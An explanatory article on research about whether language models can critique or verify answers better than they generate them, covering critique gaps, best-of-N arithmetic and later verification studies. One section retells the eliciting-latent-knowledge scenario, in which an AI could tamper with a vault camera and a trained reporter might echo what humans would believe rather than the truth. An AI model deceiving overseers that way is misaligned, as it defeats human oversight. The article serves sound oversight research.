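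Tasks with known answers also suggest that a given critic has more trouble finding errors in stronger models' answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had models answer trivia questions, solve mathematics problems and write programs, then estimate the probability that an answer was right. Models of all sizes were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. *Variation in Verification* later found that model checkers rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when those answers came from stronger models.

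### One scale for generation, discrimination and critique

Writing a summary, recognizing a bad one and explaining what is wrong with it have no natural common measure, so Saunders and colleagues compared these skills by the quality of the answers each can produce. They used best-of-N, which means sampling N answers and keeping the one that looks best.

| Measure | Which answer counts |
|---|---|
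| G (generation) | An ordinary answer, with no selection |
| D (discrimination) | Of N answers, the one that the model scores as least likely to contain a flaw |
| C (critique) | Of N answers, the one with the least serious valid critique, after the model has criticized each answer and a person has judged the critiques |

The GD gap is D minus G, and the GC gap is C minus G. The CD gap is D minus C, and it reflects flaws that a model can recognize but not explain.

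Suppose a model writes two summaries of a detective story. It objects that the first names the wrong murderer, and a labeler confirms the error and calls it critical. It objects that the second is wordy, which the labeler considers minor. C then keeps the second summary. If the labeler had instead found that the first summary named the right murderer, the critique would have been invalid, and C would have kept the first. C therefore depends on the labeler's judgment as well as the model's skill, while D uses the model alone.

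This method has several advantages over measuring how often a model classifies answers correctly. A model can classify answers fairly well just by recognizing difficult questions, but to choose between two answers to the same question it has to detect a difference between them. Best-of-N also needs no cutoff between good and bad answers, which would be hard to set fairly for models that make different numbers of mistakes. It also indicates how useful a discriminator or critic would be for training a model, without actually training one.

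Saunders and colleagues measured the quality of the selected answers by ratings from 1 to 7, by the share that labelers considered perfect, and by a win rate, which is how often labelers preferred the selected answer to an ordinary answer from the same model. With the win rate, G is 50% for every model, which makes models of different sizes easier to compare.

In everyday life, either doing something well or criticizing it can be harder. The paper gives the example of someone who smiles well in photographs but can't explain why another person's smile looks false. Criticizing a poor plot, however, is easier than writing a good story. With best-of-N, the GC gap is negative only if selecting by critiques is worse than choosing at random. A positive gap therefore shows only that the critiques contain some information about quality, not which skill is greater in the everyday sense. The gap would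 have to grow with scale to show that critique is improving faster than generation.

### The highest possible win rate

Even a perfect selector can't win every comparison, because the ordinary answer is one of the N answers it chose from. Suppose no two answers are equally good. With probability 1/N, the ordinary answer is the one that the selector picked, so the comparison is a tie and counts as half a win. In all other cases the selected answer wins. The highest possible win rate is therefore

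(1 − 1/N) × 1 + (1/N) × 1/2 = 1 − 1/(2N)

The limit on the win rate is 75% for N = 2, which the researchers used for their main results, and about 94% for N = 8. The limit is lower if the ordinary answer is a fresh sample. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the win rate is then at most N/(N + 1), or about 67% for N = 2. With N = 2, each of the three answers is equally likely to be the best, and the selector has two of them.

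Real selectors make mistakes. If a selector picks the better of two answers with probability a, its win rate in the 2022 setup is

1/4 + a/2

A selector that is right half the time has a win rate of 50%, and one that is right 60% of the time has a win rate of only 55%. A change in the win rate can therefore reflect a change twice as large in how often the selector is right. Labelers also marked some pairs of different answers as ties, which lowers the limit on the win rate further.

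### How the gaps changed with scale

The GD and GC gaps were consistently positive, except where models could not do the task at all. On summarization, Saunders and colleagues write only that both gaps "may be slightly increasing" with scale. Their error bars show ±1 standard error, so a slight trend across five models could easily be chance.

They also tried larger values of N on summarization. The benefit of selecting with the discriminator seemed to grow slightly with model size, but the benefit of selecting with critiques did not. Choosing among four answers by their critiques worked better than choosing between two, but choosing among eight may have worked worse than choosing among four, although the results were noisy. More answers should normally help, but a larger set is also more likely to include a bad answer whose flaw the critic fails to mention, which may explain the result.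 The labeler sees no serious critique of that answer and can choose it over a better one with a small flaw that the critic did find.

These experiments are the study's closest test of OpenAI's claim that scale improves critique more than summarization, and they give it little support. The GC gap grew at most slightly when there were two answers to choose from, and didn't appear to grow when there were more.

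On the synthetic tasks, larger models' critiques of their own wrong answers were generally valid more often, but the pattern was less clear than for summaries. The researchers concluded that the gaps depend on the task.

Some of this variation follows from the arithmetic of best-of-2. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the other, and the selector picks the right answer with probability a when exactly one of the two is right. Selection then raises accuracy by

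p(1 − p)(2a − 1)

The table shows the gain for a selector that is right 80% of the time.

| Accuracy of ordinary answers | Accuracy after selection | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 15.4% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 65% | 15 |
| 90% | 95.4% | 5.4 |

The selector is equally good in every row, but the gain grows and then shrinks as the model gets better at the task. This explains why the gaps vanish when models can't do a task, since there is never a right answer to pick. It also means that on a task with right and wrong answers, the gap can grow or shrink without any change in discrimination or critique.

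### Using critiques to improve answers

Saunders and colleagues also had models revise their own summaries. If a model's critiques contain information that it failed to use when writing the summary, they should help it write a better version. The larger models' revisions were better than their original summaries, while small models gained little or nothing.

Much of this benefit didn't depend on critiques, because the larger models also improved their answers when they rewrote them without one. Critiques seemed to help further only if the model wrote several and used the one it scored as most helpful. Christiano found the result suggestive but thought a win rate of about 60% was too small to be decisive. Writing several critiques also takes extra computing power, and the results may have been better when models used extra computing power to write eight revisions without critiques and select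 the best.

### What counts as faster

Later researchers have measured similar gaps, which they call generation-verification gaps. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that the term covers several different things, such as recognizing a fact more easily than recalling it and checking a solution more easily than finding it. Even for a single task, whether the gap grows with scale can depend on how researchers express it.

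*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* compared a model's overall accuracy with its accuracy on the answers it considered more likely right than wrong. The difference grew with model size, which the paper interprets as self-evaluation improving relative to generation. This measure has a problem similar to the one with best-of-2. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If a model is right 5% of the time, about 10% of the accepted answers are right. If it is right 40% of the time, about 57% are. The difference grows from about 5 points to 17 even though the checker is the same. Self-evaluation did improve with size on almost all of the paper's tasks, but the growing difference overstates the improvement.

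*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defined a gap much like the GD gap. A model wrote and scored 128 answers to each mathematics problem, and the gap was the increase in accuracy from keeping only the high-scoring answers. The paper also calculated a relative gap by dividing this increase by the largest possible increase.

Suppose selection raises a weak model's accuracy from 20% to 30% and a strong model's from 80% to 88%. The gap between accuracy with and without selection is 10 points for the weak model and 8 for the strong one. But as a share of the points each model could have gained, the gap is 12.5% (10 of 80) for the weak model and 40% (8 of 20) for the strong one, more than three times as large.

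Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in a model's initial training, but only for some ways of scoring answers, such as having the model reason before giving a score from 1 to 10. The ordinary gap showed no similar trend. Whether these experiments show checking improving faster than generation therefore depends on which gap is used. The relative gap better indicates how many of the remaining errors a model can catch, while the ordinary gap shows how much accuracy improves in practice.

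When Song and colleagues had models check one another's answers, the generation-verification gap was larger when the checker was stronger and smaller when the generator was stronger. Saunders and colleagues observed the same opposing effects with critics and writers.

### Reasons to doubt that the trend is general

Saunders and colleagues wrote that they had "no strong reason" to consider the improvement in self-critique a fundamental trend. Their training data contained more critiques of larger models' answers, so larger models had trained on answers more like their own. This could have made their self-critiques look better than those of small models, though the researchers believed the effect was minimal. The imbalance can't easily explain why larger models' answers were harder to critique, since all the critics had trained more on such answers.

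The result may also depend on which models were tested. Saunders and colleagues believed that models had only recently become large enough to write useful critiques on realistic tasks. In *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023), Luo, Lin and colleagues tested how well models judged answers to questions about mathematics, code and facts. Only large models did notably better than guessing, and even the best struggled to judge their own answers. If the 2022 models were only beginning to be able to critique, they may have been improving unusually fast at it compared with summarization, which they could already do reasonably well.

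The researchers also didn't know whether the trend would survive reinforcement learning of both the writer and the critic. Reinforcement learning can make a writer's errors more convincing, as Wen and colleagues found, but it could also make a critic better at finding them. The result may depend on which skill the training rewards. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, then had them judge another model's solutions. A model with 3 billion parameters was right 59.8% of the time before training, 55.2% after learning to solve problems and 65.7% after learning to judge solutions. Both kinds of training helped a model with 7 billion parameters, whose accuracy rose from 64.5% to 68.8% after learning to solve problems and 69.5% after learning to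 judge solutions. The models judged whether solutions were right or wrong, so the results bear more directly on discrimination than on written critiques.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that stronger ones gained less from checking their own answers. This differs from the results of Song and colleagues, who tested older models without the further training that newer reasoning models receive. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to catch.

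## Recognizing a flaw without being able to explain it

A model may give a bad summary a low score and still fail to write a critique that identifies the problem. Saunders and colleagues measured this shortfall as the CD gap, which is how much better the answers are when chosen by the model's discriminator (D) than when chosen by its critiques (C). The gap matters because a critique can alert a labeler only to the flaws it states. If a summary contains a false date but the critique is about the wording, the labeler is no more likely to notice the date, even if the discriminator's score reflected it.

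### Flaws that are hard to put into words

People also recognize things they can't explain. Saunders and colleagues give the example of telling cats from dogs, which is easy even though few people could explain why a particular photo shows a cat and not a dog. Sensing that a smile is inauthentic is similar. Anyone else who looks at the cat photo can confirm the judgment without an explanation, but a labeler who has read a long summary and missed its flaw needs to know where to look.

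A discriminator can also do well without detecting any flaw. It might recognize a labeler's writing style and have learned that this labeler's answers tend to be worse. The models learned to write by imitating labelers, so their summaries could presumably show the same styles. A score based on style would widen the CD gap even though the model had no specific flaw to explain.

A mathematical proof should be an easier case, since an invalid proof contains a step that doesn't follow, which a critic can point to. Even for proofs, Saunders and colleagues were unsure that the gap between recognizing a flaw and explaining it would close completely. A mathematician who hasn't found the bad step may still rightly doubt a two-page proof of a famous conjecture because many similar attempts have failed.

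### Where the gap appeared

On summarization, using the discriminator to select answers gave better results than using the critiques. This gap stayed about the same as models grew, even though their critiques became more helpful. The gap was also positive on 3-SAT, the logic task, but negative on addition, on the reading task RACE and, according to an appendix to the paper, on alphabetizing. It may have shrunk with scale on most of the synthetic tasks, but it seemed to grow on RACE. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gap depends on the task, and expected it to be harder to close on difficult, realistic tasks.

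### How critiques can beat the discriminator

The gap can be negative because C includes outside help from the labeler or program that checks every critique. A negative gap therefore doesn't show that a model can explain flaws it can't recognize.

Suppose a model answers the same addition problem twice, once correctly and once incorrectly. It must write a critique of each answer, and a program checks both critiques. The critique of the correct answer always fails. With probability v, the critique of the wrong answer is valid, and C keeps the correct answer. Otherwise both critiques fail, and C chooses at random. The probability that C keeps the correct answer is therefore

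v + (1 − v)/2 = (1 + v)/2

If 20% of the model's critiques of wrong answers are valid, C picks the correct answer 60% of the time, even if the model can't tell which answer is wrong. The discriminator's choices aren't checked this way. If the discriminator picks the correct answer 80% of the time, C does better than the discriminator when more than 60% of the critiques are valid.

This fits the result on RACE, where the models' critiques were almost perfect. The models were worse at detecting when an objection was warranted, but the program's check made that ability unnecessary. Saunders and colleagues consider the check a genuine advantage of involving a person, though they expected it to matter less for very large models. Writing a critique may also help a model reason about an answer, and it takes more computing power than giving a score.

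Labelers also checked the critiques of summaries, so C had the same advantage there and still did worse than D. But C used only one critique per answer, which could easily miss the most serious flaw.

### Eight critiques, or no labeler

To see how much the single critique mattered, Saunders and colleagues tried several variants of C on summarization.

| Variant | Critiques per answer | What decides between the answers |
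|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | A labeler's rating of the critique |
| C8 | 8 | A labeler's rating of the critique that the model scores as most helpful |
| Ch8 | 8 | A labeler's rating of the most severe valid critique |
| Cm | 1 | The model's helpfulness score for the critique |
| Cm8 | 8 | The model's highest helpfulness score among the critiques |

C8 did better than C, and Ch8 did better still, but even Ch8 seemed to fall short of the discriminator. Being limited to one critique therefore explains part of the gap, but apparently not all of it.

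Cm is a fairer comparison with D because no person helps. The model must write a good critique and recognize that it is good. Cm did about as well as C, and using eight critiques instead of one did not clearly help, although these results were noisy. The researchers suspected that Cm would do worse than D on the tasks where the CD gap was negative, but they did not test this.

### Choosing between honest and misleading answers

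All these comparisons relied on labelers to judge which summaries were better. For a more objective test, Saunders and colleagues used pairs of summaries that the same labeler had written to answer one question, one honest and the other with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. They tested whether the largest model could pick the honest one.

The model could choose between summaries by its discriminator score, or write N critiques of each summary and reject the one whose best critique had the higher helpfulness score. The second method improved as N grew but never matched the discriminator and appeared to level off below it. The researchers intended this comparison as an early check on a simple form of debate, in which one model answers and another objects.

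They gave several reasons not to generalize from the result. One is that the helpfulness score does not measure how serious a flaw is. Suppose the honest summary does not name someone's children, and the misleading one says that soldiers came for a girl's mother when they came for her father. If the model gives the critique of the honest summary a score of 0.95 and the critique of the misleading one 0.90, it rejects the honest summary, although both critiques are valid. A score for severity might have worked better.

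The task may also have favored the discriminator, because the mistakes in its training labels were probably mostly careless ones, which do little harm. Critiques might have done better if labelers had all missed the same kind of flaw. Larger models might also change the result.

### Training on scores or on critiques

A developer whose discriminator is better than its critic has to choose which one to train the model on. Training on the discriminator's scores uses everything it detects, but nobody can inspect the reasons for a score. Training on critiques lets people check the reasons, but it doesn't penalize flaws that the critic can't state, so the model may learn to produce answers with those flaws.

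Saunders and colleagues saw reasons to improve critiques even if discriminators work better for now. A discriminator's behavior on new kinds of answers is hard to predict, and one trained on flawed labels may prefer misleading answers. A critic can also sometimes find flaws that the labels miss. If nobody knows about a common security vulnerability, nobody will label it, but a critic might still describe it well enough for a programmer to confirm it.

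Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found signs that a judge's unsound reasons can do harm even when its verdicts are right. They compared two judge models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which choose the better of two answers and explain the choice. The judges were almost equally accurate on three benchmarks, but on one of them, HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's explanation missed the real reason for 59.0% of its correct choices, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then used each judge to train another model. The reward rose both times, but the trained model's performance improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. The two judges may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that poor reasons caused the collapse.

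A compromise is to reward a judge for both its verdict and its explanation. Kong and colleagues trained a model this way to check proofs and tested it on 94 new ones. It rejected 72.1% of the invalid proofs, while a version rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% and accepted about as many valid ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons less like those of human experts, and that rewarding both reversed the decline. So rewarding explanations doesn't have to make a judge worse at detecting flaws. But both methods compare the model's explanation with a human one, so they can't directly teach it to explain a flaw that no person has identified.

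### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problem is hardest when a model has information that people lack and could not check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it.

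To predict that picture correctly, the AI must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues ask how to train it to report such facts. Unlike the explanation in the example of cats and dogs, these facts can be easy to put into words. For example, anyone can understand the statement that the diamond is gone.

One approach is to train an added component, called a reporter, to answer questions about situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answers. But two different reporters would do equally well in training: a "direct translator", which reports what the AI has worked out, and a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

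| Situation | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theft in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| Clumsy tampering that people notice | No | No | No |
| Tampering that people can't detect | No | No | Yes |

Training can include only the first three situations, where the reporters agree. If people make mistakes in their training answers, the human simulator fits those answers better because it reproduces the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues argue only that this method does nothing to rule out a human simulator, not that training would always produce one. More cameras would help, but the researchers did not want to depend on an AI being unable to fool every camera.

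A critic trained on labelers' critiques raises the same problem. It could learn to point out the flaws it detects, or only those a labeler would have pointed out. On an easy summary these are often the same flaws, so success there doesn't show whether the critic would point out a flaw that labelers can't see. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't address problems a model can't put into words and, citing the 2021 report, suggest that this may be a core difficulty of alignment.

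*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying reliability and then having it answer as if for an ideal one. This requires the model to generalize beyond any evaluator it trained with.

### Whether current models explain what they detect

In 2026, Kong and colleagues ran proof-checking tests that give a rough equivalent of the CD gap. They had models judge 888 proofs, then compared the models' explanations with experts' analyses.

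| Model | Valid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 rejected 18.2% of the invalid proofs without adequately explaining why. It may have missed the real error in some of these, since it also rejected 21.1% of valid proofs. If it mistakenly objected at the same rate to invalid proofs whose real error it had missed, those objections would account for about half of the 18.2%. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a valid proof, and it also rarely rejected an invalid one for the wrong reason.

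Dividing a proof into smaller steps seems to help models locate errors. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether olympiad proofs were valid and, if not, which step contained the first error. GPT-5.4 judged validity correctly for 88.3% of the proofs but gave a fully correct answer, including the location of any error, for only 72.3%. When the researchers broke the proofs into smaller steps and checked some of them with formal tools, the figures rose to 93.7% and 81.4%, and the gap between them narrowed from 16.0 to 12.3 percentage points.

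Sometimes a model explains a flaw but gives the wrong verdict. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on mechanics problems, some made impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one, a gauge showed the end of a beam moving down when the other data implied that it would lift. Each reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems, but they stated the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 of these, they solved a corrected version and marked the original "solved". A program that read only the status would miss flaws that a person would learn of by reading the whole reply.

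Whether models point out a flaw can also depend on their instructions. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025), models seldom pointed out flawed premises unprompted but did so much more often when told to check for errors. Yang and Wang got a similar result when they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" in their instructions and asked for the type of flaw and a reason. Claude Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12, although three of the four models tested this way solved fewer valid problems.

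Evidence from models' internal activity is harder to interpret. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the activity of three models ranked answers to factual questions better than any measure based on the models' output probabilities. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small open models arithmetic problems with errors planted in the earlier steps. A probe of the models' internal activity detected the errors almost perfectly, while the models' stated confidence did not predict whether their answers were wrong. But the probe was also nearly useless for predicting wrong final answers, so the models may not have used the information it found. The models might also have named the errors if the researchers had asked for critiques rather than confidence.

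Like a discriminator, a probe gives a labeler a score without a reason. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training a model to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's internal activity, which could in principle supply the reason. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on such activity can leave these models unable to report particular concepts.

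## Whether today's models check better than they produce

Saunders and colleagues tested models of the same type as GPT-3 in 2022. For models from 2025 and 2026, whether checking is easier than producing depends on the task. These models recognize some facts that they can't recall, but the advantage disappears for facts that appear widely in their training data. On research plans, which have no answer key, even the best models are unreliable judges, and the main tests don't show whether they write such plans better than they judge them.

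*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier experiments found models better at checking than at producing in some cases and worse in others. Luo and colleagues found in 2023 that even the best models struggled to judge their own answers. The subtitle of *The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2024), "What It Can Create, It May Not Understand", also describes a disadvantage in checking.

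### Three kinds of gap

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre distinguish at least three kinds of generation-verification gap.

| Kind of gap | Example | Why checking may be easier | How to tell whether the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Confirming that Paris is the capital of France, compared with naming the capital | A yes-or-no decision has fewer possible outcomes than writing a name | Look up the fact |
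| Computational | Checking a completed sudoku, compared with solving it | A few simple checks can confirm a solution that took a long search to find | Run a program |
| Aesthetic | Recognizing good prose, compared with writing it | People and models can prefer work that they could not produce | No objective measure exists |

The computational gap comes from the theory of P and NP, which concerns problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it. The theory also covers only solutions that a checker can test mechanically, which excludes a written proof that skips steps.

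A wrong date in a summary is a factual error, but whether the summary leaves out too much is partly a matter of taste.

### Facts that models recognize before they can recall them

Developers rarely disclose how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, which makes factual gaps hard to study in commercial models. Davidson and colleagues therefore invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They invented 25 facts in each of six areas, including politics and medicine, and wrote each fact as ten differently worded sentences. They then fine-tuned eight open models on these sentences, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families.

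The researchers asked each model to name the cure and to say whether a proposed cure was correct, once with the right cure and once with a wrong one. None of these questions appeared in training. To score the yes-or-no answers, the researchers averaged the share of right cures a model accepted and the share of wrong cures it rejected, so a model that said yes to everything would score 50%.

All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. At some stages of training, a model verified facts well above chance but could recall almost none. The gap usually closed with more training, and sooner in larger models, although the smaller Phi model still had a gap at the end. The training loss fell steadily and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

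Next, the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to recall the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more gradually and leveled off at a higher point. A model can therefore still recognize a fact after it can no longer state it.

In a third experiment, the researchers changed the answers and rewrote every training sentence to match. The models then gave the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked to verify them. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It probably arises because the training data contained nothing to indicate that the old answer was now wrong. News reports have the same limitation, since an article about a new minister seldom lists the earlier articles it makes obsolete.

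After an update, a model can be worse at checking answers than at producing them. For example, it might write the current minister's name in its own summary but accept another summary that names the previous minister.

### How the factual gap closes in frontier models

Davidson and colleagues tested commercial models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families on three kinds of facts that receive different amounts of coverage: closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. The facts dated from 2002 to 2024.

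The models could neither recall nor verify the facts with the least coverage. With more coverage, they could verify facts that they could not reliably recall, and with still more, they could do both. The gap between verifying and recalling closed at earlier dates for stock prices than for basketball scores, and it never fully closed for lottery numbers.

For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, for an average of 84%. These figures exaggerate the advantage of checking, because a model can get half of yes-or-no questions right by guessing but can hardly ever guess a full score. Suppose the model recognizes a share k of the scores and guesses on the others. Its average is then

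k + (1 − k)/2

An average of 84% gives a k of 68%. By this rough estimate, the model recognized 68% of the scores and could recall 50%, which narrows the gap from 34 points to 18.

Davidson and colleagues apply this to two people who disagree about a score, one of whom is right. If GPT 5.4 checks each claim separately, it accepts only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases it accepts both or neither, so the two people at least know they need another way to settle the disagreement.

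Letting the models reason for longer did not close the gap. The gap was wider in smaller models made by distillation, which trains a model on a larger model's output. These models kept more of their ability to accept true statements than of their ability to reject false ones, which a checker needs to find errors. The smallest GPT 5.4 model sensibly refused most questions about poorly covered facts, since it could answer few of them, but it was less cautious when asked to verify claims.

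The size of the gap also depends on which wrong answers a checker sees. "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". In a test on the Billboard Hot 100 music chart, models were less likely to reject a song that had held the stated rank in a nearby week than another song chosen at random from the top ten. They had the most trouble with songs from the week just before or after. A capable model's mistakes are more likely to resemble these near misses than random answers, so tests with arbitrary wrong answers may overstate how well a critic would catch that model's mistakes.

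### Problems with checkable solutions

In experiments by Song and colleagues on mathematics problems, only the relative gap grew with scale. They conjectured that, with suitable ways of scoring answers, the relative gap rises by a constant amount each time the computing power used in initial training doubles. This amount can differ between model families.

The way Song and colleagues averaged the relative gap also affects how to read this trend. They calculated the gap separately for each question and then averaged the results, so a tiny improvement on an easy question can count for a lot.

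| | Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard question | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Average | 59% | 60% | 50% |

Filtering raises average accuracy by one percentage point out of a possible 41, but the average relative gap is 50%. Stronger models have more questions they almost always get right. If filtering easily removes their few errors on these questions, the relative gap can grow even if the models are no better at checking answers to hard questions.

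Some models gained nothing from checking. With nearly all scoring methods, the gap was zero or negative for small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B, even though they solved a fair number of problems. Most models also failed to improve by filtering their answers on tasks that required retrieving information. A model that filters its own answers can only choose among the ones it wrote, and if it can't recall a fact, the right answer may not be among them. This is compatible with the finding that models recognize facts before they can recall them, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer and asked about it.

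A model's advantage in checking over producing can also disappear with training. Song and colleagues repeatedly had models filter their own answers, then trained them on the ones they kept. Within a few rounds the advantage fell to about zero, regardless of the model's size, and the answers became less varied. The models had learned to produce what they could already recognize as good, so another round of checking could add little.

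Something similar may explain why stronger models gained less from a separate check in the tests by Lu and colleagues. A model that gains little may still be a good checker, since it may already have used most of what it can detect when writing its answer. But its critiques of its own answers will seldom give a labeler information that the model could have used and didn't.

### Flaws planted in research plans

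Many tasks given to current models, such as planning an experiment, have no short answer that a program can check. A mistake in the plan can waste months of work. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) call judging a plan in advance a "first-gate" filter, without which AI research agents may carry out flawed plans on a large scale.

Ebadian and colleagues tested this kind of judgment with 1,858 pairs of experiment plans. One plan in each pair described an experiment from a paper selected for special presentation at a leading machine learning conference. The other was the same plan with a flaw that a language model had added. The edit might give one method more tuning than the method it was compared with, or let a method use information from the test data. A typical plan was about 1,050 words long, and the edit changed about 2% of the text.

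Each model saw every pair of plans twice, with the order reversed the second time, and got credit only if it chose the sounder plan both times. Random guessing would earn credit 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 declined to judge 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest.

The order of the plans strongly affected some models. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time when each order was scored separately, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When models got just one order right, it was usually the one with the sound plan first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

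Models often noticed the flaw and still chose the wrong plan. In one pair, the edited plan excluded failed runs from a method's win rate. One model called this exclusion a red flag when it read the original plan first, but said it isolated the effect of interest perfectly when it read the original second. Other models treated a flaw as a strength because the plan disclosed it, described it in detail or followed common practice.

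On a set of harder pairs, models chose better when told that one plan contained a flaw, and better still when told the type of flaw. Much of the difficulty was therefore in deciding which concerns mattered. The CD gap is a different problem, in which a model's score reflects a flaw that its critique doesn't mention.

A labeler usually has to judge whether a single plan is sound, with no nearly identical plan to compare it to. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each plan separately, every model did worse. Opus 5 scored the sound plan higher in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

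Several features of the test make these percentages hard to interpret. The researchers removed pairs that some models had found easy, which lowered the scores. Based on reviews by people with graduate training in machine learning, they also estimated that about 14% of the pairs were invalid, often because the edited plan was a reasonable alternative. But each plan had only one planted flaw, whereas a real plan may have several that interact.

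The reviewers were checking the test and knew that one plan in each pair had been altered, so their answers don't provide a human score for comparison. The researchers also didn't measure how often models introduce such flaws when planning their own experiments. The results show that models are unreliable at checking, but they don't show that models are worse at checking than at producing.

### Choosing between research proposals

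Two sound proposals can still differ greatly in value. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to find weaknesses that existing safety tests miss. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

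At first, researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only preferences in which a researcher was strongly confident. The final test kept 92 pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time.

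The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The others scored as low as 41%, and all the scores were within the range expected from guessing, which is about 40% to 60% for 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if each had a 3% chance of reaching 60% by luck, at least one would do so about 44% of the time. Still, Fable 5 may have some skill, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer.

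General capability predicted the scores poorly. Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, however, ranking the models is risky.

Part of the problem was that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though their instructions included the researchers' guidelines not to focus on this. This seemed to drive 42% of the models' choices when both proposals answered the same question, and 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels, fairly close to the human estimate.

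The comparison with people is also uneven, because the researchers could discuss the proposals and change their minds, while the models judged alone. The test kept only pairs that a researcher felt strongly about. Over the full set of proposals, the researchers had agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Matching the labels would show that a model shares these researchers' preferences, not that the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

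Models may now be better at writing good research proposals than at choosing between them, but Baig and colleagues did not compare the two skills. A direct test would have the same model write several proposals and choose the best, then carry out both its choice and one picked at random. If its choice led to better research on average, the model would have a positive GD gap on a task where the 2022 method of asking labelers works poorly.

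### Shared blind spots

A model can be good at checking in general and still miss the errors in a particular answer because it would have made them too. Suppose one model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. A critic would also answer 90% of the 1,000 correctly, and it catches errors only on the questions it would get right. The number of errors it catches depends on how many of those 100 questions it would also get wrong.

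| Overlap between the models' failures | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| No more than expected by chance | 90 | 10 |
| Twice as much as expected by chance | 80 | 20 |
| Complete | 0 | 100 |

When Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on stock prices, each model was right more than 90% of the time, but both were wrong on the same question more than twice as often as if their errors were independent. Prices on some dates probably get less coverage, which would make them harder for any model. Models from two companies can therefore get the same questions wrong even if neither copied the other.

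The errors made in answering and in checking overlap most when a model checks its own answers. The model can still catch some errors, because it may recognize a right answer that it failed to recall, or reason more carefully the second time.

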